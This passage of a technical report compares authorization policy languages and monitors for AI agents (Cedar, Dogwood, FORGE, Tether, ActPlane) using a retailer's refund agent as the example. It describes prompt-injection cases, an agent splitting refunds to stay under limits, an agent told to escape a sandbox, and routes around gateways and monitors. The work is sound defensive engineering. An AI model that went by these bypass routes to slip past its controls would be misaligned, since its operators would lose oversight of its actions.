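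In OPA, the policy author also has to make prohibitions override permissions. If a colleague adds a second `allow` rule for loyal customers and forgets `not under_review`, a loyal customer under fraud review gets the money, because OPA allows a request if either rule holds. In Cedar, the new `permit` could not override the existing `forbid`. For a file that several teams edit, this is probably the most important practical difference between the languages.

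In 2024, AWS hired the security firm Trail of Bits to compare the policy languages Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA, the last of which bases permissions on relationships. Trail of Bits listed ways a policy system can go wrong (a threat model) and identified the language features that reduce each threat. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes how another firm, Doyensec, built on this analysis with 27 test cases. Teleport paid for Doyensec's work, and its own access-control product was also tested.

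Rego failed 18 of the 27 cases and Cedar failed four, but these totals are a poor way to rank the languages. Some results are untested predictions, and six cases did not apply to Cedar, sometimes because it lacks the risky feature. Rego also failed a scaling test with 1,000 sets but passed with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests that the timing was noisy. Teleport discourages using the framework to compare languages.

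The individual cases are more useful. Rego failed those on undefined values, negating an undefined value, and always producing an explicit decision. The retailer's file has two of these problems. If the account status is missing, `under_review` is undefined, so `not under_review` is true and the refund goes through. Both languages are marked "fail" for enforcing a deny rule when an error occurs. Cedar's result is a prediction, but it agrees with Cedar's documentation.

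### Expressiveness and readability

Rego can express more than Cedar. If the retailer wants to check that a refund does not exceed the combined price of the returned items, Rego can add up the prices. Cedar has no general loops, so other software would have to calculate the total first and supply it as a field. Cedar also lacks regular expressions and has only simple wildcards. Cutler and colleagues call Rego's extra power "a blessing but also a curse", because small changes to a policy can unexpectedly affect its speed.

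In speed tests on three sample applications, Cedar's own developers found it 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, but the difference is small in absolute terms. In the file-sharing application, Rego's median time rose from 76 to 676 microseconds as the data grew, which is still under a thousandth of a second. An agent's model takes far longer than that to produce a reply.

Cutler and colleagues judge Cedar to be at least as readable as Rego, but say this is subjective. Most of them worked at AWS, and their sample applications rely on nested groups. Cedar handles these natively, while Rego needs a graph search to follow them. The refund rule has no nested groups, and its Rego version is shorter than its Cedar version.

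AWS claims that auditors without a technical background can understand its Cedar example on bulk discounts, and that single policy reads almost like English. But to know what a set of rules allows, an auditor has to read every policy that could apply and know that `forbid` overrides `permit`. An auditor who read only the retailer's `permit` would wrongly conclude that an account under review can receive $120.

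Egan argues in *OPA vs Cedar (Amazon Verified Permissions)* that comparing only the languages misses much of the work, since companies also have to package, distribute, enforce and audit policies. Egan was writing for Styra, the company that created OPA, and so had an interest in the wider comparison, but the point is fair. A retailer that already routes its agent through AgentCore has a strong reason to use Cedar, even if it prefers another language's syntax.

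### Catching misspelt fields with a schema

A schema lists the actions, fields and data types that a policy may mention. AgentCore generates one from the tool definitions that agents already use. These follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and give each tool's name and parameters. For the refund tool, the central part of the schema might look like this:

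```
action "RefundTarget___process_refund" appliesTo {
  principal: [OAuthUser],
  resource: [Gateway],
  context: { input: { orderId: String, amount: Long } }
};
```

`Long` is Cedar's whole-number type. If the programmer types `context.input.amuont < 500`, Cedar's validator rejects the policy because `amuont` isn't in the schema. It also rejects a comparison of `orderId` with a number. Without validation, a `permit` policy with this typo would produce an error at every request. The engine would ignore the policy, and customers would soon complain that no refunds were going through. The same typo in a `forbid` policy would disable the prohibition without prompting any complaints.

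The validator can also catch mistakes copied from documentation. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* warns that action names need three underscores between the target and the tool, but the example in AWS's overview has two. A policy with two would refer to an action that does not exist.

However, a schema built from tool definitions describes the tools' parameters, not the contents of login tokens. Cedar looks up token fields by a text label, so if the programmer consistently writes `"acount_status"`, the policy is valid but never finds the field. The prohibition would then never apply in the first version of the fraud rule, but would apply to every customer in the `unless` version, which the retailer would notice within minutes.

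Cutler and colleagues proved that a Cedar policy that passes validation will not cause certain kinds of error if the request and data match the schema. Other errors remain possible. For example, Cedar failed Doyensec's test on arithmetic overflow and missing entities.

### Proving things about a set of rules

A valid policy can still contain conditions that are never met or always met. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". Every field exists and has the right type, but no customer can qualify because the rule's author wrote "and" instead of "or". Another AWS example permits a discount when the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, which covers every order.

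To find such mistakes, Cedar's analysis tools translate policies into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Consider a pair of AWS policies that contradict each other:

```
permit:  tier is Gold               and  amount < 100
forbid:  tier is Gold or Platinum   and  amount < 500
```

The tool uses the solver to look for a request that satisfies the `permit` but not the `forbid`. Any request that satisfies the `permit` has the Gold tier and an amount below 100. That amount is also below 500, so the `forbid` applies too. No such request exists, so the `permit` can never have any effect. A programmer might find the same problem by testing a few refunds, but the solver covers every possible amount at once. When Cutler and colleagues ran trials to check whether rewritten policies still allowed the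 same requests, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents open-source tools for these checks. The tools can also detect a `permit` that another `permit` makes redundant, and compare two versions of a policy set. In one example, an author adds a condition to an `unless` clause, so that the ban on discounts for limited-edition products applies only above 200 units. The comparison shows that the new version is more permissive, even though it is longer and looks stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount.

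The solver can also answer questions specific to a business. For example, the retailer could ask whether its rules ever allow a refund of zero or less. They do, because −50 is less than 500. It's unclear how a payment system would handle a refund of −$50, but adding `context.input.amount > 0` to the rule would prevent such refunds.

Rego has no equivalent guarantee. It descends from Datalog, a logic language, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they give the same answers. Cutler and colleagues conclude that an analyser for Rego would be difficult to build. An analyser for a restricted part of the language is still possible, and the retailer's short file would probably fall within that part. Cedar's designers restricted the whole language, so they had to leave out features such as loops.

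Amazon's gateway also analyzes policies while the agent is running. When the agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway evaluates the policies before it knows any arguments and leaves out tools that would always be denied. AWS says the model then cannot attempt to call them, although a model might still guess a tool's name, in which case the gateway would refuse the call.

These checks cannot show whether $500 was the right limit for the retailer. If the programmer types 5000 instead, the policy is still valid, satisfiable and free of contradictions. AWS also lets policy authors switch the findings off. *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) describes a hands-on test in which the option `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` was used to add a rule that permits every action. That rule was a deliberate base for later prohibitions, but the same option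 would let through a rule that permitted everything by accident.

### A classifier's score inside a Cedar rule

Since June 2026, AgentCore policies have also been able to use scores from the Bedrock Guardrails classifiers. Suppose the refund tool has a free-text field called `reason`, which the agent fills with the customer's explanation. The retailer could refuse refunds whose explanation looks like a prompt injection:

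```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::PromptAttack(
    ["PROMPT_INJECTION"], [context.input.reason]
  )["PROMPT_INJECTION"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.4"))
};
```

When the agent calls the tool, AgentCore sends the text in `reason` to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The policy engine compares the score with 0.4, the default threshold for this type of attack, and blocks the refund if the score is higher. The comparison is deterministic, but an error in the score can still lead to a wrong decision.

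A customer might write, "Ignore my last message, it's the kettle that broke, not the toaster." If the classifier scores this at 0.45 and the threshold is 0.4, the engine refuses a legitimate $120 refund, because `forbid` overrides any `permit`. A well-disguised injection that scores 0.3 goes through. Raising the threshold blocks fewer legitimate requests but lets more injections through, and lowering it does the reverse, a trade-off that AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* acknowledges. Formal analysis could prove that the engine blocks every score above 0.4, but not that the classifier scores every injection above 0.4.

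The score can also vary for identical text. Jinno wrote a rule against violent content with a threshold of 0.2 and sent the same threatening Japanese sentence four times. The gateway blocked it three times, and Jinno suspects that the score fluctuated around the threshold. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a Cedar rule that uses a classifier can give different decisions on the same message.

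Jinno's test also revealed a difference in how errors are handled. When one classifier rule covered two models from different providers, the gateway refused even harmless requests to one of them, with a message that it could not evaluate the policy. The gateway had failed closed, meaning it blocked the requests because the check itself broke. Cedar instead ignores an ordinary `forbid` rule that produces an error. A programmer who knows only one of these behaviours could easily misjudge the other.

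For the card-number rule, the retailer could use another new effect, `suppressOutput`. It checks the result after an action has finished and withholds it if the classifier finds sensitive data. Jinno used it successfully to withhold replies that contained email addresses. It suits replies and order lookups, but it cannot stop a refund because the payment would already have gone out. It also blocked every reply when the agent streamed its text piece by piece, as many chatbots do, so Jinno had to turn streaming off.

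### What the engine cannot take into account

Apart from such scores, a policy engine works with the structured fields it receives. It can compare `amount` with 500, but if the request has no currency field, it treats 450 dollars and 450 pounds alike. It also cannot determine whether a customer's explanation is plausible, because Cedar's wildcards and Rego's regular expressions only match patterns in the `reason` field.

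Ordinary Cedar also considers one request at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones. If the agent splits the $620 refund for the coffee machine into two refunds of $310, each is below $500 and matches the `permit`, so the engine allows both. An application that calls Cedar directly can keep a running total in its own database and add it to the context of each request. AgentCore also accepts policies in Dogwood, whose conditions can refer to earlier actions in the same session, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

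## How can a rule depend on what the agent did earlier?

The retailer's agent may refund $500 or more only after a supervisor has approved the refund, but the refund request alone cannot show whether that happened. The retailer could track approvals in its own code or use a policy language whose rules refer directly to earlier events.

AWS released such a language, Dogwood, in August 2026. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the reference page for using Dogwood in AgentCore, the language builds on Cedar. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and `permit` and `forbid` work as they do in Cedar. Dogwood adds a clause, `when temporal`, for conditions on what the agent has already done.

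### The approval rule in Dogwood

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of events that AgentCore records as the agent works. A `request` event contains the arguments of a tool call. If the tool succeeds, a `response` event adds its output. If a policy denies the call or the tool fails, AgentCore records an `error` event.

Suppose the retailer adds a tool called `request_approval`, which shows a supervisor an order number and an amount and returns the supervisor's answer. The rule for large refunds could then be:

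```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount >= 500 }
when temporal {
  formerly within 30m
    AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___request_approval"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
      input.amount: context.input.amount,
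      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

`formerly within 30m` is true if an event matching the description in braces occurred in the past thirty minutes. Inside the braces, `input.orderId` is the order ID in the earlier approval, and `context.input.orderId` is the order ID in the refund being decided. The order IDs must match, and so must the amounts. The `eventResource` line, which AWS requires in every such condition, restricts the search to events at the same gateway.

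The `output.approved` value comes from the tool, so the model cannot satisfy this rule by writing that a manager agreed. But the model chooses the order number and amount it submits for approval, so the supervisor has to see those values. The approval tool also needs its own `permit`. Without one, AgentCore denies the call and records an error instead of the response that the refund rule requires.

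AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* contains almost the same rule for a bank, where refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval. That version checks that the approval and the refund are for the same disputed charge, but not that they are for the same amount. If a supervisor gave approval expecting a $620 refund, the rule would also allow a $2,400 refund for that charge.

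Both versions have another gap. `formerly` stays true for the full thirty minutes, so the agent could issue the same $620 refund twice. The operator `since` can limit an approval to one use:

```
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.orderId: context.input.orderId
  }
  since within 30m
    AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___request_approval"::response{ ... }
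};
```

The dots stand for the same four lines as before. The exclamation mark means "no", so the condition is true if a supervisor approved the refund in the past thirty minutes and no refund for that order has completed since then.

| Earlier events in the session | Next refund request | With `formerly` | With `since` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $620, order 48213 | Deny | Deny |
| Approval of $620 for order 48213 | $620, order 48213 | Allow | Allow |
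| Approval of $620 for order 48213 | $620, order 51907 | Deny | Deny |
| The same approval, then a completed refund | $620, order 48213 | Allow | Deny |

Cedar still keeps no history. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a field in Cedar's context. The interpreter fills in that field from the event history, and Cedar then evaluates the single request as usual. For the approval rule, the field would in effect hold "true" or "false".

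The retailer could use the same operators to guard against other mistakes. A rule could require the order number in a refund to match the output of an earlier order lookup, which would stop the agent from refunding an order number it had invented. A rule on `error` events could block refunds for a few minutes after the gateway refuses an attempt to open another customer's order.

### Adding up refunds, and the concurrency error

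Dogwood's `sum` can stop the agent from getting round the limit with two refunds of $310, if the retailer replaces `context.input.amount < 500` in its rule for small refunds with a running total for the order:

```
when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long). (
    (sum x for (x: Long), (p: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund"::request{
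          eventResource: resource,
          input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
          input.amount: x
        } && tp(p)
      )
    )) == refunded && refunded < 500
  )
};
```

The condition adds up the amounts of all refund requests for this order in the past 24 hours, including the current one. The variable `p` marks each event's place in the history, so two refunds of $310 are counted separately. The first brings the total to $310 and goes ahead. The second brings it to $620, so this `permit` no longer applies and the agent needs a supervisor.

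A related operator, `count`, can limit the number of refunds in an hour. It counts events rather than people, so it can't enforce a rule that two different supervisors must approve. Two approvals from the same supervisor would pass the check.

The rule above adds up `request` events, even though only completed refunds cost money, because a total of `response` events would leave out refunds still in progress. InfoQ recounts an AWS example in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a cap of $5,000. None has completed when the engine decides on them, so a rule that added up `response` events would allow all three.

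| Transfer | Total of completed transfers | Rule on responses | Total of requests, including this one | Rule on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The rule on responses lets $6,000 go out. The two rules differ by one word, and a test that sends transfers one at a time would not reveal the difference. Agents often make several tool calls in parallel, so the error can occur without an attacker.

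Adding up requests has a drawback, because a refund that fails for a technical reason still uses up the allowance. It's unclear whether refused refunds count too. In *Authoring temporal policies*, AWS describes the `request` event as "recorded for each authorized request", but in its post on the bank's rules, denied attempts also count. If refused requests count, a $620 request that the gateway refused for lack of approval would block a later $20 refund on the same order. If the refund tool also accepts negative amounts, a refused request for −$300 would lower the total and allow a larger refund. The retailer would have to test this before relying on the rule.

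Not every rule can check for requests. The one-use approval rule has to check for completed refunds, because otherwise the current request would match itself and block every refund. This exposes it to the concurrency error, so two $620 refunds sent together after one approval could both pass. AgentCore decides one request at a time within a session, but it can decide the second before the first refund has completed. The payment system could catch the duplicate by refusing to refund more than the order cost.

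Such rules are easy to get wrong, even in AWS's own samples. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (AWS, 2026) describes seven controls for a bank's trading agent. In a republished copy, the rule meant to cap trades at $60,000 per session adds up the `cost` field of price lookups rather than trades. The rule meant to suspend trading after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser instead permits trades only when there has been no recent contact.

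Another problem is that all seven samples are `permit` rules, and one matching `permit` is enough to allow an action. A $15,000 trade based on an outdated price would go ahead because the approval rule permits any trade below $25,000. This behaviour is correct for the retailer's two refund rules, since a small total and a supervisor's approval are alternative grounds for a refund. Controls that must all hold at once need `forbid` rules or a single `permit` with several conditions.

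### What a history costs

A rule that depends on an agent's earlier actions is only as reliable as the record of those actions. InfoQ reports that the Dogwood project requires trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between different tenants' histories. Evaluation can also slow down as the event log grows. AWS intended the first open-source interpreter for experiments and testing, not production. It has since announced a Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses the Dogwood language.

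The history can become a privacy problem because `response` events contain what tools returned. The retailer's event log could collect card numbers from order lookups unless the lookup tool leaves them out. AgentCore deletes events after 24 hours.

Using temporal conditions also means giving up Cedar's formal analysis. The retailer could no longer use a solver to check whether any refund of $500 or more can go through without an approval. InfoQ reports that AWS created a separate language so that ordinary Cedar policies would remain analysable. Dogwood's compiler still rejects a rule that names a tool or field missing from the schema, but it would accept `response` in place of `request`.

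AgentCore allows at most 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy and a window of 24 hours. The refund total uses two operators, `sum` and `formerly`. The window is the tighter constraint for a shop, because a customer might return one item on Monday and another on Thursday.

The most serious limitation is that a rule can use only the history of one session. A session is defined by the user's identity and an identifier that the calling software supplies. If a customer opens a new chat and the retailer's software assigns a new identifier, the refund total restarts at zero. AWS therefore warns that a per-session limit is not a security control against a determined caller, and lists a daily cap across all of a customer's sessions among the rules that Dogwood cannot enforce in AgentCore. The retailer would have to keep the daily total in its refund database.

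The same scope can also work against honest customers. If a supervisor approves a refund after the customer has left, the approval doesn't count in the next chat. Whenever the retailer adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore also ends the open sessions. The next request fails with an HTTP 409 error, and the software has to start a new session with an empty history. A customer whose refund was approved a minute earlier would then need a second approval. Retailers could affect fewer customers by updating these policies at night, when fewer sessions are likely to be open.

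### Tracking influence with FORGE

Dogwood's history records what happened and when. If an agent reads a confidential file at 10:00 and emails a supplier at 10:05, a temporal rule can block the email, but the event log does not record whether the file influenced it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that tries to record such influence. It builds a graph with a node for each message, tool call and tool result, and an edge from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Policies are rules in Datalog, the logic language from which Rego descends.

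In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document (event 3), then a secret file (event 5), and tries to send an email (event 6). FORGE supplies these facts, with the names adapted here:

```
untrusted_input(3).
secret_input(5).
external_send(6).
depends_on(6, 3).
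depends_on(6, 5).
```

The policy has five rules. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and":

```
tainted(E)    :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E)    :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).

has_secret(E) :- secret_input(E).
has_secret(E) :- depends_on(E, F), has_secret(F).

deny(A)       :- external_send(A), tainted(A), has_secret(A).
```

The first rule marks the supplier's document as tainted. The email depends on the document, so the second rule marks the email as tainted too. The third and fourth rules pass the "secret" label from the file to the email in the same way. The email now meets all three conditions of the last rule, so FORGE blocks it before it leaves.

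The second and fourth rules are recursive, meaning each refers to itself. If one agent copied the secret into a note and a second agent emailed the note, the label would pass from file to note to email, and the policy's author would not have to anticipate the number of steps. An email that depends only on the supplier's document, or only on the secret file, does not trigger this rule.

In its graph, FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on every message in its input, because no one can tell from outside which message affected the result. For a single agent with one long conversation, "may have influenced" therefore comes close to "happened earlier". The two differ more when several agents work from separate inputs.

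Palumbo and colleagues tested this kind of rule in only five trials, using an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. When only a prompt told the agent not to leak data, it sent the secret file to the attacker all five times. With FORGE, it never sent the file and still completed the harmless email task each time.

A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Every configuration below also used a simple defence built into the benchmark, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Each row averages five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks.

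| Defence added | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FIDES, an existing policy, forbids consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's context, which makes the agent nearly useless for jobs such as acting on incoming email. The provenance policy instead checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. It completes almost twice as many tasks as FIDES for about the same protection, but still fails a quarter of the tasks the undefended agent could do. Picking tools in advance loses fewer tasks but lets through over three times as many attacks.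 A company whose agent can move money might accept the tasks lost under FORGE, while one whose agent only books meeting rooms probably would not. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably resist more of the attacks unaided.

The results on customer service are more favourable to enforcement. Palumbo and colleagues translated the written policies of an airline and a retailer in the benchmark τ²-Bench into Datalog, including a rule that tracks how the customer paid for an order. They ran three models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, four times on each of 164 tasks, with and without FORGE. All the agents had the written policy in their prompts.

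With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked something, where success rose by 31.1 percentage points for the airline and 8.3 for the retailer. When FORGE refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct its mistake and finish the task. The benefit varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 points on the airline tasks, while Gemini got slightly worse. The benchmark tests compliance with the same policies that FORGE enforces, so a company can't expect equal gains on tasks where its rules don't match its definition of success.

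Another experiment tested a rule similar to the retailer's approval rule. In a multi-agent system that researches drug side effects, an agent had to register through a tool before querying a US government database, and each new agent session needed its own registration. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The agents typically tried the query, were refused, registered and tried again, which raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

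With 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks, the median decision time was 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's code.

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies will not run if it intercepts every relevant action and the graph includes every relevant event and dependency. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses it, and the remaining successful attacks on AgentDojo occurred in the agent's final text, which FORGE did not check. Its policies also have no operators for time, so a limit of three refunds an hour would require tracking timestamps manually, and Dogwood is the better tool for that rule.

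### What Tether proves

Dogwood and FORGE rely on tool calls whose effects are known. This assumption fails for an agent that can run any shell command, because a short Python script can upload a file that the command never mentions. *Tether*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, handles such agents by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system. It records the program's requests to the operating system, translates them into actions such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`, and keeps the command's changes only if the policy allows every action.

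Tether also attaches labels to files. When an agent copies a sensitive inventory into a public report, the report becomes sensitive, and so does any later copy of it. A rule can therefore allow an upload command before the copy and deny the same command afterwards. *Tether* notes that Dogwood, which has an event log but no labels on files, can follow data only over a fixed number of steps.

The policy engine is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Some of the proofs cover the policy language in general, showing for instance that adding a permissive rule can never override a denial and that the order of the rules makes no difference. Others cover one policy of 24 rules, for which the researchers proved seven properties over action sequences of any length. Two of these are that data labeled "Secret" never leaves the local network and that the agent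 cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. A language model drafts these proofs, and Lean checks them and rejects any that are invalid.

| System | What the guarantee covers | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Properties of the engine's formal model, and questions about single requests | The facts in the request |
| Dogwood | No formal analysis of temporal conditions | The event history and the author's rule |
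| FORGE | A denied action does not run | Interception of every relevant action, and a complete graph |
| Tether | Seven properties of one policy, over sequences of any length | The translation of system calls into actions |

The last entry matters because Tether's proofs apply to the translated actions, while an attacker works with the real operating system. If the translation misses a way of copying a file, the copy never receives its label and the proof gives no protection. The researchers tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and with an agent instructed to break out. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the gaps it found. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name.

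On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless ones. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model as the monitor, caught 89.2% of the harmful runs when the researchers gave it the same policy. It wrongly blocked 3.5% of harmless runs overall, compared with 4.7% for Tether. Tether's scope excludes background processes, databases and attacks that can be detected only by judging content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers also refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks, so a company writing its first policy should expect more false blocks. Some would be hard to avoid under any policy, because a search command such as `grep -r` opens every file in a folder and Tether has to treat the agent as having read the secret ones.

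## Where in the software stack do the checks run, and what do they cost?

A refund limit applies only to refunds that pass through an enforcement point. The retailer can place this point in the agent's code, in the agent's framework, in a separate process beside the agent, at a gateway, or in the operating system. A check close to the agent's code can use more of the conversation, but the agent's programmers can more easily forget or work around it.

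| Place | What it can see | What it misses | Who usually controls it | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Anything the program knows | What a tool does once it starts | The agent's programmers | Code paths where nobody added the check |
| Framework hooks | Messages and tool calls that the framework handles | What a tool does once it starts | The agent's programmers | Calls that skip the framework |
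| Sidecar process | Whatever the agent's software sends it | The rest of the conversation | The team that runs the servers | Calls the agent doesn't forward |
| Gateway | Tool names, arguments, results and the caller's identity | The agent's reply to the customer | A security or platform team | Tools the agent reaches by another route |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections | The meaning of text, and amounts inside a request | Whoever administers the machine | Effects on other machines |

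### In the application and its framework

The simplest check is an `if` statement in front of the function that pays refunds. It can use the whole conversation and the customer's record. But the retailer's security team would have to read the agent's code to find the limit, and a second agent with its own payment function would need its own copy of the check.

An agent framework is a library that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. Popular frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI offer hooks, points where the framework pauses to run someone else's code. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit attaches its policy engine to these hooks, so Microsoft can promise policy checks without rewriting the agent. The hooks cover only calls made through the framework. If a programmer fixes an urgent bug with code that calls the payment service directly, any refunds that code issues go unchecked.

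Checks in these two places usually run in the same process as the agent. Runtime Guard, a security vendor, quotes a note in Microsoft's documentation that the toolkit's engine and the agents share "the same trust boundary". This matters little for the retailer's agent, which can call only a few fixed tools. An agent that writes and runs its own Python code in that process might be able to switch the checks off.

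A more ordinary danger is that someone forgets a setting. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a developer who adds the toolkit to an agent but never loads the policy files. The engine then allows every action, while the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". In its launch post, Microsoft had argued that security should be the default because people tend not to adopt it when it is optional. The toolkit has a strict mode that refuses any action without an explicit rule, but the company using it has to turn that mode on.

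### In a sidecar

A sidecar is a separate program that runs next to the agent, often in its own container on the same machine. The agent's software requests decisions from the sidecar over a local connection. A misbehaving agent can't access the sidecar's memory, and the team that runs the servers can update the sidecar without changing the agent.

Running the checks in a separate process doesn't ensure that the agent uses them. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, mosiddi (2026) recommends running the open-source agent OpenClaw with the toolkit as a sidecar and says that this enforces policy over the agent's operations. But Microsoft's *Securing OpenClaw with the Agent Governance Toolkit* begins with a warning that OpenClaw does not call the sidecar on its own. Programmers at a company using this setup have to write code that calls the sidecar before each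 tool runs.

The guide's sample deployment file could mislead readers because it would not enforce any policies as written. It gives OpenClaw a `GOVERNANCE_PROXY` setting and mounts a folder of policies for the sidecar, but the guide's roadmap lists OpenClaw's support for that setting and the loading of policy files from that folder as future features. A company that deployed the file unchanged could detect the problem from the sidecar's count of checks, which would stay at zero even though both containers were healthy.

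A proxy that intercepts tool calls without relying on the agent's code would solve this, and Microsoft has one on the same roadmap. Until it is available, the sidecar depends on the agent's programmers almost as much as an `if` statement in the agent's code does.

### At a gateway

Amazon's AgentCore runs the check at the gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS says this lets security, compliance and operations teams set rules without changing the agent's code. The check also works the same way whichever framework the programmers chose.

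AWS promises only that the gateway intercepts every agent action "through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway". If the retailer's agent also holds a password for the payment system, it can pay a refund without going through the gateway. The retailer therefore has to keep that password out of the agent's reach and configure the payment system to accept refunds only from the gateway. Both are done in network and account settings, so someone reading the Cedar policies can't tell whether they were done.

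Some traffic passes through the gateway without a policy check. MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, also lets a server offer prompts and resources, which are texts and data for the agent to read. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that policies apply only to tools and that the gateway always allows prompts and resources. If the retailer's programmers published order records as resources instead of through a lookup tool, no Cedar rule would apply, and the card numbers in them could reach the model.

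The gateway also can't check the agent's final reply unless the company routes the reply through it. When it checks a tool call, it has only the contents of that call, not the rest of the conversation. The classifiers that AWS added to AgentCore policies in June 2026 can assess a text field in the call, but they launched in five regions, while the policies had launched in thirteen. When the classifiers launched, a company with its gateway in Ohio could enforce the refund limit there but not the prompt-injection check.

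When the gateway refuses a call, it returns an error to the agent. For a $620 refund that no rule permits, AWS's sample message would read "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". The message doesn't include the fact that a supervisor could approve the refund, so the retailer would have to put that advice in the system prompt or in its own software.

### In the operating system

All of these checks cover only the tool call, so they can miss what a script does after a permitted shell command starts it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must use to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

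A company might want its coding agent to run the tests before it saves a change to the shared code. In ActPlane's language, adapted to a Python project, the rule could be:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tests-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest before committing."
```

The first line attaches a label to the agent's process, and every program the agent starts inherits the label. If a labelled process tries to run `git commit`, ActPlane ends the process unless the tests have succeeded since the last change to a Python file. This applies whether the agent runs the command directly or through a script. Besides `kill`, a rule can use `block`, which refuses the operation before it happens, or `notify`, which only sends the agent a message. ActPlane sends the text after `because` back to the agent.

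ActPlane also lets the agent write rules for itself, since the agent has read the project and can identify the command that runs the project's tests. The kernel accepts a new rule only if it doesn't loosen any rule loaded before the agent started.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules taken from real software projects. For each rule, a coding agent produced two harmless sequences of actions and three violations: one direct, one through a script and one hidden in a file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed all 190 sequences under several kinds of enforcement. The tested agent ran on the open model Qwen3.6-27B and could continue after any refusal. A language model judged whether the agent complied in the end.

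| Enforcement | Violations corrected, of 114 | Harmless sequences wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, tracking data at the tool level | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The methods did about equally well on direct violations, but those that watched only tool calls caught almost no hidden ones. The two ActPlane rows show the effect of explaining a refusal to the agent. Without the explanation, the kernel detected nearly as many violations, but the agent corrected itself after only 31.4% of the detections, compared with 97.7% when it received the reason. AgentCore's default message resembles the unexplained refusal.

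ActPlane still interfered with almost a quarter of the harmless sequences, mostly because another model had translated the rules too broadly. The test also favours ActPlane, since two of the three kinds of violation were designed to avoid tool-level checks. A company whose agent can't run commands would not get this benefit.

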